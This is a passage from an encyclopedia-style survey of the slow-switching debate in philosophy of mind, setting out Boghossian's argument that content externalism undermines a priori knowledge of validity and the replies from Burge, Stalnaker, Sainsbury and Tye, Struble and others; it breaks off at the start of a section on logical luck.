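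De Sá Pereira adds an argument from logic. Suppose someone reasons at two o'clock, "If it is raining now, I will stay at home. It is raining now. Therefore, I will stay at home." The rain stops by six, but his reasoning is still valid, because we must assess all the steps in the context in which he took them. Peter reasons on Twin Earth, where "Pavarotti" stands for Twin Pavarotti and "water" for XYZ. So de Sá Pereira concludes that the words stand for those things in every step, including those that draw on memory.

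This argument is weak. A defender of cohabitation can agree to assess every step on Twin Earth and still hold that a man on Twin Earth who remembers an earthly river is thinking of water. The rule about contexts also comes from David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives, which covers words like "now" and "here", and De Sá Pereira himself argued in 2019 that "water" is not such a word. "Here" has the same meaning everywhere, roughly a rule for getting from the context to a place, whereas "water" means different things on the two planets.

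Ludlow and Sven Bernecker also argued from evolution that memory would have little survival value if it stored contents unaltered, because an animal needs information that fits its present surroundings. De Sá Pereira points out that the opposite case is just as easy to make. An elephant matriarch has to remember where to find H₂O in a drought, and if her memory came to be about something else, the herd would die.

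The chief objection to replacement is that it makes accurate memories false. Peter's memories of baths, rain and a river derive in the normal way from real events. On this view, they all become false at some point during his stay, although he has not lost or confused any of the information in his brain. Kevin Falvey found it hard to believe that a move could annul everything a person's years on Earth had contributed to her concepts. Boghossian also rejects replacement as an implausible view of how we attribute concepts.

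De Sá Pereira replied in 2016 that the Orwellian label is unfair. He argues that the boy's thoughts about water were true and remain so, and that only the grown man's memories are false. We already accept that memories can be false, as when someone confuses Pavarotti with Plácido Domingo. He thinks a change of surroundings can produce the same kind of error without any fault in the brain, and gives an example from his own life. As a child he believed, like most people in his homeland, that an "ounce" was a single species of big cat. He once followed the tracks of a "brown ounce", which was a puma. Decades later, at a zoo, he pointed to a jaguar and told his son that he had followed that animal's tracks when he was his son's age, except that the one he followed was entirely brown.

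But his memory of the brown cat seems to have been accurate. His mistake was to think that the cat was the same kind of animal as the one in the cage, and a person can make that mistake without losing a concept. Even if the example succeeds, a switched person's memory is no longer a reliable source of information about the past, as de Sá Pereira concedes. He had given up the view by 2019.

Replacement also exposes externalism to another of Boghossian's arguments, from 1989, known as the memory argument:

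1. If Peter has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he once knew.
2. Peter has forgotten nothing.
3. He can't now know that water is wet, because he has lost the concept of water.
4. So he never knew that water is wet.

The same reasoning applies to what Peter once knew about his own thoughts. Whether people know what they are thinking today would then depend on where they live later, which is absurd. Bernecker answers that "forget" has two senses. In the narrow sense, people forget when their brains lose information, which has not happened to Peter. In the wide sense, they also forget when a change of surroundings deprives them of a concept. Premise 1 is true only of wide forgetting and premise 2 only of narrow forgetting, so the memory argument itself equivocates on "forget". The answer seems right, but it commits its defenders to a kind of forgetting that involves no change in the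 brain. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both those who make the memory argument and those who reply to it overlook what scientists have learned about memory.

Replacement also needs a reason to think that the present environment determines the content of both thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes a difficulty that Jane Heal raised in 1998. Suppose that Oscar, who has been switched, says that water is the only thing he now drinks, but that many years ago he drank water fortified by gin. If we assume that both uses of "water" have the same content, we could start from the first, which is about what he drinks now, and conclude that both are about twater. But we could equally start from the second, which reports a memory of Earth, and conclude that both are about water, so the assumption doesn't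 settle which one he means.

Sanford Goldberg has suggested that in such cases we should by default interpret people in relation to their current environment. But we may override this default if, for example, they intend to report a particular past event from memory, especially if they would reject the local interpretation on learning of the switch. Peter probably meets both conditions. If someone told him about his journey, he would presumably say that he had been remembering the liquid at home. So Goldberg's guidelines support the natural description of Peter's memory as being about water.

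### Inheritance

Inheritance lets Peter keep his accurate memories. Stephen Schiffer first proposed this kind of reply in 1992, in answer to Boghossian, and Burge developed it in 1998. In Faria's illustration, "Laura was confident that she would get the prize", the pronoun "she" refers to Laura because it depends on the name that came before it. Linguists call this dependence anaphora. According to the anaphoric account, Peter's second use of "water" depends on his first in the same way, as if he had thought:

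- I played in water as a child.
- This glass is full of *that*.
- So this glass holds the liquid I played in.

Burge explains the dependence by what he calls preservative memory. A self-verifying judgment contains the thought it is about, and preservative memory similarly brings back the content of an earlier thought unchanged, through a causal chain leading back to that thought. Peter therefore does not have to work out what he was thinking before he can think it again. Even reasoning that takes only a few seconds depends on this kind of memory, because a thinker at the last step must still have the content of the first.

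This is a good description of much ordinary reasoning. Someone who begins a proof with "let *n* be a prime number" and mentions *n* again ten lines later is still talking about *n*. She hasn't picked out a number a second time and found that it matches the first. Nor is it strange to say that Peter's second premise is false. He believes that the glass holds the stuff he remembers from childhood, and he is wrong about that in the way anyone might be wrong about what is in a glass.

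The trouble starts if Peter thinks of the glass first. His use of "water" is then about the liquid in front of him, and when he turns to his childhood, the word inherits that content:

- This glass is full of water.
- I played in *that* as a child.
- So this glass holds the liquid I played in.

On Burge's solution, if Peter looks at the glass before he reminisces, the glass premise is true and the memory premise is false, so he misremembers his childhood. If he reminisces first, he is wrong about the glass instead. This is hard to accept, because the order of the premises makes no difference in logic. Jessica Brown raised this objection in 2004, and it is Boghossian's reason for finding the solution implausible.

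A defender could avoid this result by letting memory supply the content whichever thought comes first. But then, when Peter starts with the glass, his thought about it must take its content from a memory he has not yet recalled. Accounts of the reply also differ on which thought should supply the content. Faria's version starts from the memory and keeps it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be more natural to take both uses of "Pavarotti" as referring to the singer on Twin Earth, which makes Peter's memory false, as replacement does.

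A related difficulty is that people may form premises independently and only later put them together in conscious thought, as Laura Schroeter remarks in a passage De Sá Pereira quotes. Suppose that Peter looks at the glass in the morning and judges that it is full of water. He has lived on Twin Earth for decades, so his judgment is about twater, and it is true. That evening he remembers the river and combines the two thoughts. If the memory determines the content, his belief about the glass is now false, although neither the glass nor his opinion of it has changed. The defender might say instead that the evening thought is a new one. But then Peter's argument does not use the belief he formed in the morning, and one of the main purposes of reasoning is to draw conclusions from what we already believe.

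The pronoun comparison is least convincing here. Speakers use "she" to refer to someone they have just mentioned, but Peter was not referring back to anything when he made his judgment about the glass.

Boghossian's published reply to Schiffer was that other arguments might also seem valid on reflection alone but be invalid for some reason other than an equivocation on names. An account of how "Pavarotti" refers would not address such arguments. Burge's account is not limited to names, since memory can preserve the content of "floats on water" just as easily. But it applies only where one part of an argument takes its content from another. It does not cover Paul, the boy who believes that all *chats* have tails and that not all cats do, because he uses two different words and does not know that they express one concept.

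*How Burge avoids externalist equivocations* (Rykowska 2008) examines four ways of defending Burge against the charge. Three appeal to the role of memory in reasoning, and Rykowska rejects them because of their consequences for knowledge and meaning. The fourth adds a premise to Peter's argument. This seems the most promising to Rykowska, but it no longer depends on the word keeping the same content.

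### Fusion and indeterminate reference

De Sá Pereira sets out another way to avoid the equivocation, based on François Recanati's theory of mental files, but adds that Recanati does not clearly endorse it. On Earth, Peter opened a file for information about the liquid in rivers and taps. On Twin Earth, he added information about a different liquid to the same file because he never noticed the change. On this proposal he therefore has one concept, whereas on the cohabitation view he has two.

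If the merged concept stands for water and twater together, both premises are false, because Peter did not play in both liquids as a child and the glass does not contain both. The inference is valid, but this reading makes an ordinary remark about a glass of water false for no good reason.

The merged concept might instead apply to anything that is either water or twater, as "jade" applies to two minerals. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is still false because the glass does not hold the liquid Peter played in. The inference is therefore invalid, even though "water" has the same content throughout. Someone could make the same mistake by reasoning that two rings contain the same mineral because both contain jade. The inference would be valid only if "water or twater" counted as a single liquid. Tye's point about deference also counts against both kinds of merged concept, since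 experts on Twin Earth would say that "water" refers only to the local liquid.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Recanati himself proposes that Peter is too confused for either use of his word to have a determinate referent. Equivocation requires the word to have one determinate referent in one premise and a different one in the other. If neither use has a determinate referent, Peter has not equivocated.

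Unlike the other proposals, this one does not say which premise is false. If we take "water" to mean H₂O throughout, the memory premise is true and the glass premise is false. If we take it to mean XYZ throughout, the reverse holds. One of Peter's premises is therefore false on either interpretation, but there may be no fact about which one.

T. Parent, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that this changes the case, because Boghossian stipulated that Peter had undergone a slow switch, and that includes "Pavarotti" now referring determinately to Twin Pavarotti. The objection is not quite decisive. Boghossian can stipulate where Peter goes and how long he stays, but what Peter's words refer to as a result depends on the correct theory of content. Still, Burge's original story includes occasions when the traveller is "definitely thinking one thought" and others when he is definitely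 thinking its twin. Anyone who defends indeterminacy must deny that such a story is possible for a traveller who never learns of his moves.

Indeterminacy is most plausible soon after the switch. As Heal observed, someone asked what he meant by "water" after two or three days on Twin Earth might mention last week's bath, the ice he skated on last winter and the contents of the glass in front of him. This list includes both liquids, and neither is clearly what he means. But after forty years Peter would have countless local samples to mention. If his word still had no determinate reference, nothing he had said about his kettle in that time would be definitely true. Externalists wanted to avoid calling all those remarks false, and this result is hardly better.

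### Not knowing which argument one is making

De Sá Pereira's objection applies even if one of these accounts is correct. Suppose the anaphoric account is right, and consider Peter's earlier argument that Pavarotti once got wet because he floated on water. The argument is valid whether it is about Pavarotti and water or about Twin Pavarotti and twater. In the first case both premises are true, but in the second case one premise is false, because Peter remembers Pavarotti floating on water. These are therefore different arguments, and Peter can't tell by reflection which one he is making. De Sá Pereira concludes that Peter is "blind" to his own reasoning as well as to the contents in it, and that the attempt to protect externalism from doubts about rationality has encouraged those doubts.

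Sorgiovanni (2015) raises a similar difficulty in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*. Burge takes a person's reasons for a belief to be rational relations between mental states. Sorgiovanni argues that, given Burge's views about content, slow switching can prevent people from knowing what their reasons are.

These objections do not show that Peter commits a fallacy. If a repeated word is guaranteed to keep its content within an argument, he might know that his argument is valid without knowing exactly which valid argument it is. That would answer Boghossian's original complaint that Peter could not know whether his inference was valid.

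But this answer is limited, because only replacement and fusion remove the second concept. On the anaphoric account Peter still has two, and he can have a water thought and a twater thought in mind together without inferring anything from them. The transparency of difference is then false, even if his inferences are safe. He is also less able to correct himself. Suppose a reliable friend tells him only that this glass does not hold the liquid he played in. Peter can work out that one of his premises is false, but to find out which, he would need to know whether "water" in his argument had its old content or its new one.

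## The response that the reasoner is rational but mistaken

Suppose every attempt to give Peter's word "water" a single content fails, and he uses both the concept water and the concept twater when he concludes that this glass holds the liquid he played in as a child. An externalist can still defend his rationality by adding a false premise that Peter never states, which makes his argument valid. Alternatively, the externalist can admit the fallacy but deny that a rational person must be able to avoid it by introspection, which means giving up the first of Boghossian's three incompatible propositions.

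### A premise that nobody states

In Robert Stalnaker's example of the hidden premise, which Boghossian discusses at length, John looks at a harbour, points to a bow and thinks "this ship is an aircraft carrier". He then points to a stern and thinks "this ship is British", and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. But the bow and the stern belong to different ships, so his premises are true and his conclusion is false. (Bozickovic's woman at the harbour made the opposite mistake, taking one ship for two.) If *a* is the first ship, *b* the second, *F* "is an aircraft carrier" and *G* "is British", John's argument is *Fa*; *Gb*; so ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx), which is invalid.

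Stalnaker thinks that John is best described as also presupposing that this ship is that one. With this premise, *a* = *b*, added, the argument is valid, and John's only mistake is about ships. In Stalnaker's view, we presuppose most things by not recognising the possibilities in which they are false. He is therefore not claiming that John has ever wondered whether there are two ships, or that John's brain stores the premise in some form.

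Parent's chapter "Content Externalism Does Not Imply Wayward Reflection" defends a similar view of Peter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the view, Peter tacitly assumes that his two concepts refer to the same thing. His hidden premise is then that twater is water, or that Twin Pavarotti is Pavarotti. A rational person can reason from a false premise like this, and Peter's unlucky history explains why he accepts it.

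The proposal has an advantage over replacement and inheritance because it leaves both of Peter's stated premises true. He remembers his childhood correctly, and he is right about what is in the glass. He has only mistaken one liquid for another, which is how most people who knew his story would describe his error.

Boghossian objects that Peter cannot set out to judge that twater is water, since he believes he has only one concept. If the thought came to him by accident, he would mistake it for the trivial thought that water is water, and he would see no need for it. Boghossian quotes an example from Laura Schroeter, in which someone thinks that Bush smirks and that Bush swaggers, and concludes that someone both smirks and swaggers. It does not seem to this person to be an open question whether both thoughts are about the same man.

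The hidden premise is also hard to apply to the man who heard Paderewski twice, because adding a premise can make an invalid argument valid but can't stop two beliefs from contradicting each other.

Stalnaker can accept most of this, because his hidden premise is part of the theorist's description, and John and Peter need not think it. But he then has to say when a theorist may add such a premise, since any invalid argument becomes valid if we add the right one. We could excuse someone who falls for the argument about Henry the rabbit by adding the premise that all cowards have long ears. Some people do reason badly, and a theory that could always excuse them would be useless for judging anyone's reasoning.

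Boghossian finds in Stalnaker's remarks the beginnings of a restriction on when we may credit someone with a presupposition. We may credit John with his because he would understand the claim that this ship is an aircraft carrier and that one isn't, and would not find it contradictory. It is doubtful that Peter passes this test. Someone correcting him would have to say that the liquid in the glass is twater and not water, but Peter has one word for both, so he would hear the contradiction that it is water and not water. The person correcting him would first have to teach him that there are two liquids, and how philosophers think this affects his concepts. We can say at most that Peter would accept the distinction after enough instruction.

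Boghossian thinks this is too weak and gives a mathematical example. Suppose he offered an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without realising that it depended on the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that he had perhaps never considered. A good teacher might persuade him to accept the conjecture, but it would be odd to say that he had presupposed it all along.

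He also argues that the proposal is circular. Peter must come to accept the distinction rationally, and on the traditional view this requires him to avoid simple logical errors. We would therefore be relying on Peter's rationality to justify adding a premise that was supposed to show he is rational.

A defender could look for a premise that Peter can already understand, such as "the liquid in this glass is the liquid I played in". Boghossian allows that Peter could think "this is that" of the two liquids, and Peter could understand someone who denied it without any lessons about Twin Earth. But this premise is the conclusion of Peter's argument, so adding it makes the argument valid only by making the other two premises unnecessary. John's hidden premise is more useful because "this ship is that one" does not by itself imply that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour.

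### The regress

Even if Peter could have the hidden premise in mind, it would contain the concepts that he cannot tell apart. Jessica Brown raised this problem in 2004. We can write it out by numbering each occurrence of "water" in Peter's reasoning:

1. Let *w*₁ be the occurrence in the memory premise and *w*₂ the occurrence in the glass premise. The argument needs a link between them, because their contents differ.
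2. Add the premise *w*₃ = *w*₄, where *w*₃ is meant to have the content of *w*₁, and *w*₄ the content of *w*₂.
3. Peter cannot tell by reflection whether *w*₃ matches *w*₁ or whether *w*₄ matches *w*₂, since all four occurrences seem the same to him. If the original gap needed a premise, these two gaps need premises as well.
4. Add *w*₅ = *w*₆ to link *w*₁ with *w*₃, and *w*₇ = *w*₈ to link *w*₄ with *w*₂. There are now four gaps.

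Each new premise replaces one gap with two, so after *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ gaps. The same regress would arise for Peter's sister, who has never left Earth. Her occurrences of "water" all match, but if she had to assume this before relying on them, she would never reach a conclusion.

Parent replies that the regress may be harmless, and may even be the right way to describe Peter's mind. This is plausible if tacit assumptions take no mental effort. For example, someone who believes that nobody in the room is over three metres tall also tacitly believes that nobody is over four metres tall, or over five, and so on indefinitely, without having to think any of these thoughts.

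But tacit assumptions that take no effort to hold may not explain why Peter's inference is rational. If it is rational only because of the first assumption, and he may rely on the first only because of the next, and so on, we never reach anything that makes him rational. If at some point he may rely on a match without assuming it, we could have allowed this for *w*₁ and *w*₂ without adding the hidden premise.

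Philosophers call this kind of reliance "trading on identity", which John Campbell discussed in 1987. A reasoner trades on identity when they draw a conclusion that depends on two thoughts being about the same thing, without including that as a premise. Everyone who infers that Laura is a blonde Canadian does this, because nobody adds the premise that Laura is Laura. The regress suggests that all reasoners must trade on identity somewhere. An account of Peter's rationality therefore has to explain why doing so can be reasonable even when the two thoughts are about different things.

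### Content that depends on a purpose

Stalnaker's treatment of the ships is part of a broader view of how we describe what someone is thinking. As Boghossian presents it, a thinker is something that can make its actions depend on how the world is and tends to act on how it takes the world to be. We describe these capacities by saying which possibilities the thinker treats as open. Different descriptions suit different explanations, and the right one may depend on the situation of the person giving it (the "attributor").

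The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Peter's memory of Lake Taupo. To explain why he greets Twin Pavarotti like an old acquaintance, we might say he has a false memory of Twin Pavarotti. For other purposes, we might say he has an accurate memory of Pavarotti. On this view, both descriptions can be legitimate because no further fact settles what Peter is really thinking.

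Stalnaker therefore rejects the question of whether Peter has one "water" concept or two. He compares it to asking whether Peter has two folders labelled "water" in a mental filing cabinet, or threw the old one out and moved its contents into the new one. He thinks replacement and Burge's account of memory each contain some truth, but both wrongly locate the change inside Peter. On his view, transparency holds because a description that explains someone's rational behaviour has to make that person's thoughts transparent.

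Boghossian replies that an attributor's purposes and beliefs also have content. If what Peter thinks depends on what Anna wants to explain, there must be a fact about what Anna wants. Either this fact does not depend on another attributor, and so some contents are fixed independently, or it depends on a third person, whose purposes raise the same question. Stalnaker would have to justify an exception for some contents or show that the dependence can continue from one attributor to the next without making all content unstable.

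The encyclopedia attributes the same view to Henry Jackman, but Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, distances himself from it. He thinks Stalnaker may be open to Boghossian's objection because Stalnaker gives priority to the attributor's context. Jackman's own theory gives priority to the thinker's priorities instead, so that when a person's commitments conflict, we should interpret their words so that the commitments they would keep if they noticed the conflict come out true.

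The commitments that matter most can change with the situation. Suppose Frank, an adopted seven-year-old, has covered his school with graffiti. A speaker who says the principal should call Frank's mother probably means the woman raising him, but if the same speaker says Frank gets his freckles from his mother, they probably mean the woman who gave birth to him. The speaker's beliefs about mothers may be the same both times, but different ones matter most.

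Jackman applies this to a man who unknowingly moved to Twin Earth at twelve and is now fifty-two. The man says he remembers how freezing the water was when he swam in Lake Ontario as a boy. If he is simply reminiscing, his belief about that swim matters most, and he is talking about water. If he is deciding whether his family would enjoy swimming in the lake they are about to visit, his beliefs about local lakes and his complaining children matter more, so he is probably talking about twater and misremembering.

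According to Jackman, an argument has only one context, so "Pavarotti" refers to the same man throughout Peter's inference. The inference is therefore valid, although one of its premises is false. What the word refers to depends on all of Peter's commitments together, so the order of the premises makes no difference, and Jackman avoids the strangest consequence of the anaphoric account.

However, Jackman must assume that a single inference cannot combine contents from two contexts, which is close to what Boghossian disputes. Like the anaphoric account, his view also has trouble with premises formed at different times. If Peter's childhood matters more to him in the evening, the words that expressed a true belief about the glass that morning express a false one when he reasons with them that evening. To work out which premise is false, he would have to know which commitments he would keep,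 which he might not know until he learned that they conflict.

### Treating two thoughts as the same

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, in their 2012 book *Seven Puzzles of Thought*, accept that Peter commits a fallacy. They compare him to someone who hears this argument:

- All reindeer have four legs.
- Rudolph is a reindeer.
- So Rudolph has four legs.

The speaker uses "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a human being in the conclusion, and the hearer doesn't know this. The argument is invalid, but the hearer has good reason to think the name is unambiguous and would be unreasonable to reject the argument. Sainsbury and Tye also compare Peter to someone who does the wrong thing after deliberating well on the information available. We may regret the result without faulting the deliberation.

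Boghossian takes their proposal to be that people can be rational either by avoiding fallacies or by rationally believing that their inferences contain none. The second way requires a second-order belief, a belief about one's own thoughts. Since Peter can't compare water with twater directly, his belief would have to mention the word. He would have to believe that he would express the same concept with "water" in both premises.

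Few people have such beliefs. To pick out concepts in this way, a thinker needs a public language and the concept of a concept. Many people who could make Peter's mistake have never thought about concepts, so Sainsbury and Tye would need another explanation of why those people are rational.

The second-order belief must also be rational, and Boghossian doubts that we can say what this means without circularity. If Peter reached the belief by inference, that inference must either be free of fallacies or have the support of a rational third-order belief, and so on. The second-order belief also contains concepts, so we can ask whether Peter can tell those apart.

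In a postscript to the paperback edition, Sainsbury and Tye gave up the appeal to second-order beliefs. They now say that people *treat* two uses of a concept as the same, which doesn't require them to believe anything about concepts. For example, Peter would think it made no difference if someone replaced the second "water" in his argument with "it": whoever floats on water gets wet; Pavarotti once floated on it; so Pavarotti once got wet. They add that merely lacking a belief can be rational. A reader is rational in not believing that her book will explode in ten seconds, even if she has never considered the possibility. Similarly, Peter is rational in not believing that someone has moved him to another planet.

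This brings Sainsbury and Tye close to Campbell. Boghossian is sympathetic, because he thinks anyone who makes an inference in some sense takes the premises to support the conclusion. But he worries that careless people also treat their thoughts as consistent. The pundit who contradicted himself about welfare was as confident as Peter. If treating one's reasoning as sound were enough to justify it, the pundit would be justified too.

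Sainsbury and Tye could require that the inference still seem valid after reflection, and that the thinker have no reason to doubt it. Boghossian answers that a careless enough pundit might pass this test too. He adds that when an argument strikes someone as valid, they are already having a thought about it, which brings back the concepts that "treating" was meant to do without. According to Boghossian, replying that the pundit's mistake is plain to see and Peter's isn't assumes what is in dispute, namely that two concepts can differ without the thinker being able to tell by introspection.

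This last answer seems too quick, because we can tell the two men apart without any theory of concepts. If each had an afternoon to think and no new information, the pundit would withdraw his remark unless he were unusually stubborn, while Peter would find nothing to withdraw. Boghossian could reply that this thinking must itself be rational, and ask what makes it so. But a theory of rationality may have to take some ability to reflect for granted, and his own account does, since it requires people to avoid simple fallacies by introspection.

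### Why sameness seems beyond question

Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, explain what it is like to treat two thoughts as the same. Suppose a photograph of Emmanuel Macron in his office starts a train of thought. You remember that he is the youngest French head of state since Napoleon, wonder which of them is shorter, and notice a novel on his desk. Throughout, it seems that you are thinking about one man, and this appearance has three features:

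- It is obvious, because you connect the thoughts automatically, without reasoning.
- It is incontrovertible, because from where you stand you cannot imagine how Macron could fail to be Macron.
- It is epistemically basic, meaning that any evidence you could offer for it would be less certain than the identity itself.

By contrast, if you suspect that a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel grew up to be the president, you may become convinced of it, but the identity will never seem incontrovertible in this way. Even an identity that does seem incontrovertible stops seeming so when you ask whether two of your thoughts were about the same person. Schroeter and Schroeter infer that the appearance comes from automatic processes that bind information together in the mind, much as a file does.

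This helps explain Peter's confidence. He has one file for "Pavarotti" and one for "water", so his thoughts about each seem to concern a single topic. In a version of the story that Schroeter and Schroeter discuss, he sees Twin Pavarotti floating in a hotel pool, remembers Pavarotti floating on Lake Taupo, and concludes that Pavarotti is doing now what he did then. They say his premises contain different concepts and his conclusion has no determinate content. He therefore equivocates, but they consider him blameless because he relied on a normally reliable appearance.

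Schroeter and Schroeter can say that Peter is both rational and mistaken because they distinguish two standards. One concerns how well a person's mind is working at a given moment, and Peter meets it, since he is neither careless nor confused in any ordinary way. The other concerns how he should keep his beliefs in order over the years. They think concepts belong to this second standard, and call them regulative ideals because a concept marks how a thinker's information ought to be organised, whether or not it is already organised that way.

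Their main argument for this is about evidence. Peter formed his belief about Lake Taupo from what he saw there. If the belief is now about Twin Pavarotti, that evidence no longer supports it, since Peter did not see Twin Pavarotti at the lake. If the belief is now about neither man in particular, no evidence could support it. In the first case Peter should discard everything he learned about Pavarotti on Earth, and in the second he should discard the whole file. He would do far better to split the file and keep what is true in each half, which he can do only if his old belief has kept its old content.

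Opponents such as Simon Prosser and François Recanati preserve transparency within a single moment of reasoning but give up stable content over time. Schroeter and Schroeter allow that this approach may suit psychologists who want to predict what Peter will infer next. This concession matters for Boghossian's argument because he wanted to use one notion of content both to explain what people do and to judge whether they are rational. If no single notion can serve both purposes, Peter may be illogical under one notion and rational under the other.

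### Warrant for an inference that may fail

Even if Peter is blameless, he may not have good grounds for his conclusion. Philosophers call good grounds for a belief or an inference "warrant", and warrant can be fallible. For example, a person who sees a realistic wax apple may have warrant for believing that it is an apple. Several recent accounts try to explain how someone could have warrant for trading on identity even when the thoughts don't match.

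Mikkel Gerken's account relies on what he calls inferential presuppositions. Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, illustrates them with Nina, who infers from "Bob is bald" that someone is bald. This inference commits Nina to certain claims about what would make these thoughts true, even if she has never thought about truth. Gerken describes such commitments as "should-be beliefs". Roughly, Nina presupposes any claim that, given her reasoning, she ought to believe if she had the concepts for it and considered it.

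Gerken's inferential presuppositions arise from the inference, whereas Stalnaker's or Parent's hidden premise exists before the inference and forms part of it. The presuppositions consist only in the thinker's exercise of a competence, in this case the ability to handle repeated concepts. Peter presupposes that his two concepts refer to the same thing because he competently handles them as if they did. He does not need a thought that contains either concept, so the regress of premises does not start.

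The two proposals also differ about whether the argument gives Peter warrant for his conclusion. If he relies on a false hidden premise, it apparently does not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On Gerken's view it does, because the competence Peter uses tends to lead people to the truth.

Struble accepts that Peter's inference is warranted but doubts that the presupposition contributes anything. Struble argues that the competence is reliable in normal circumstances and Peter is not at fault for using it, which is enough for warrant on Gerken's own principles. A commitment that merely results from using the competence therefore adds nothing. Gerken compares the case to a person who hallucinates a vase and has warrant for believing in it, partly because of a presupposition that things are normally as they seem. Struble replies that the perceptual ability is what supports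 the belief, and that mentioning the presupposition only specifies which ability it is.

Struble also complains that Gerken doesn't explain why the competence is reliable, or whether its reliability depends on experience. If it does depend on experience, people would need empirical evidence to know that their inferences are valid, and Boghossian would be right that externalism threatens the a priori status of logic.

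Krista Lawlor holds that we may reasonably take our inferences to be valid even if we do not know that they are. Suppose you see a cat sneeze, then see that it has an ear missing, and conclude that a sneezing cat has a missing ear. If someone replaced the cat with a lookalike between the two glances, your inference was invalid. You can't rule this out by reflection, but the inference is still reasonable.

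According to Struble, Lawlor explains this by the care people take with their information. Ravi, who has many beliefs about tigers, hears from his usually reliable friend George that jaguars are a kind of tiger. If Ravi doubts this, he does not add facts about jaguars to his beliefs about tigers, which Lawlor calls screening. If he believes it at first and later learns that it is false, he removes the facts about jaguars, which she calls pruning. The better he screens and prunes, the more warrant he has for treating his tiger thoughts as thoughts about one species.

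Struble objects that "better" has two meanings here. It could mean that Ravi is more careful, and he can perhaps know a priori that he is careful. It could also mean that he is more accurate, which depends on whether his ways of recognising tigers work. People usually learn this from experience, as when a dog owner finds out which markings are rare in a breed. If Ravi's test for tigers is bad, careful screening will still fill his store with mistakes. So the warrant that Lawlor describes is largely empirical, although she wanted it to be a priori.

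### Reasoning in a normal environment

Struble proposes replacing transparency with a weaker principle called translucency. Content is translucent if a rational thinker can, *in any normal situation*, reason univocally and avoid equivocation by a priori means alone. Peter's situation is abnormal, so he is not a counterexample.

The principle depends on what makes an environment normal. Struble examines this through four mistakes about natural kinds, such as species and minerals. In the first, Oscar learns at school about a locust that hatches every thirty years. Later a katydid that looks the same completely replaces the locust, and Oscar keeps using the same word without noticing. Struble compares him with people who think the two minerals called jade are one, people who don't know that flu has different strains, and nineteenth-century German psychiatrists who believed that all mental illnesses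 were forms of a single disease, "unitary psychosis".

| Word | What the thinker fails to notice | Result | Can it cause hidden equivocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jade" | There are two minerals in the same surroundings | One concept, which covers both | No |
| "Flu" | Similar strains regularly replace one another | One concept, which covers them all | No |
| "Unitary psychosis" | There are many illnesses and no single process behind them | One concept, which refers to nothing | No |
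| "Thirty-year locust" | One species has replaced another, once and completely | Two concepts under one word | Yes |

The first three mistakes lead to false beliefs but not to equivocation. According to Struble, this is because each use of the word draws on the same store of beliefs, images and testimony, which connects every use to the same things in the world. A belief about jade is connected to both minerals, whichever one prompted it. In Oscar's case, however, the store connected his earlier thoughts to locusts and connects his later ones to katydids.

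In both the flu and locust cases, one thing replaces another unnoticed, but they differ in whether the replacement is normal. For Struble, a concept's normal environment consists of the features of the surroundings that help fix what the concept refers to, including which kinds of thing are present, how far the thinker can range and what patterns hold there. "Normal" in this sense does not just mean common. A concept of a natural kind takes time to establish, because its function is to represent something stable. Strains of flu come and go within that time, so their replacement is normal, and the concept covers them all. No katydids replaced locusts while Oscar was acquiring his concept, so the later replacement is abnormal.

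In a normal environment, a reasoner can avoid equivocation by treating two uses of a concept as the same if they draw on the same store of information and there is no sign that anything is abnormal. The reasoner can apply this rule without investigating the world. Struble also argues that people are warranted in assuming that their environment is normal until they have evidence against it, and that this default warrant is a priori.

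A critic may object that if the validity of an inference depends on the environment, reasoners need evidence about the environment. Struble reads Campbell as holding a similar view, that perceptual experience is what entitles us to trade on the identity of something we are watching. Ruth Millikan goes further and holds that univocal reasoning is always empirical. Struble answers the objection with a point from Burge. Someone can know that there was a loud noise without knowing what caused it or that sound travels through changes in air pressure. Similarly, a thinker can be sensitive to whether two thoughts match without being sensitive to everything that makes them match.

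Translucency correctly implies that Peter's sister can reason about her two lakes without first ruling out a journey to Twin Earth. It also explains why transparency seems so plausible, since philosophers usually think about people in normal environments, where the two principles give the same results.

But the principle may be less informative than it looks. An environment counts as abnormal for a concept when it changes in a way that falls outside the conditions that fixed the concept's reference, and such a change is also what would give a thinker a second concept. So it is unsurprising that hidden equivocation happens only in abnormal environments. Struble can reply that the time a concept takes to become established gives an independent test, but this test is vague. If lookalike species replaced one another every forty years, it would be hard to say whether a long-lived observer had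 one concept or several.

Struble develops the account only for concepts of natural kinds, and it is less clear how often environments are normal when a community fixes a concept's content. Someone who travels constantly between London and New York might have a single concept for "endive" that covers both vegetables, like the concept of flu. But an American who settles in London is more like Oscar, and such moves are ordinary.

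Struble concludes that Oscar's equivocal inference has the same a priori warrant as a valid one. Oscar follows the same rule as a person whose locusts are still there, and he has no more reason for suspicion. Both have done equally well by any standard they could apply from the inside, though only the other person's inference is valid.

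## The response that good reasoning depends partly on luck

Some externalists accept that Peter equivocates and that no amount of reflection would have prevented it, and they blame his failure on bad luck. They keep externalism and give up the idea that good reasoning is wholly within the reasoner's control.

### From moral luck to logical luck

Our judgments of what people have done often depend on things they could not control, even though it seems unfair to blame people for such things. In Faria's example, a reckless driver goes through a red light. If the street is empty, he has only broken a traffic rule, but if a child runs out and he hits her, he has done something far worse, although he drove the same way. Philosophers call this moral luck, and it became a major topic in ethics after an exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel in 1976. The law has long recognised something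 similar. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), an English court held the owners of a reservoir liable for damage to a neighbour's mine, although it found that they had not been negligent.

Our judgments change when the driver has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two drivers who take every precaution. One of them hits and kills a dog that runs in front of the car, but we are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other.

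Sorensen (1998), in *Logical Luck*, argued that logic involves luck of this kind too. People cannot avoid some logical errors. Their lack of control often excuses them, but not always, for reasons that Williams gave in the moral case.

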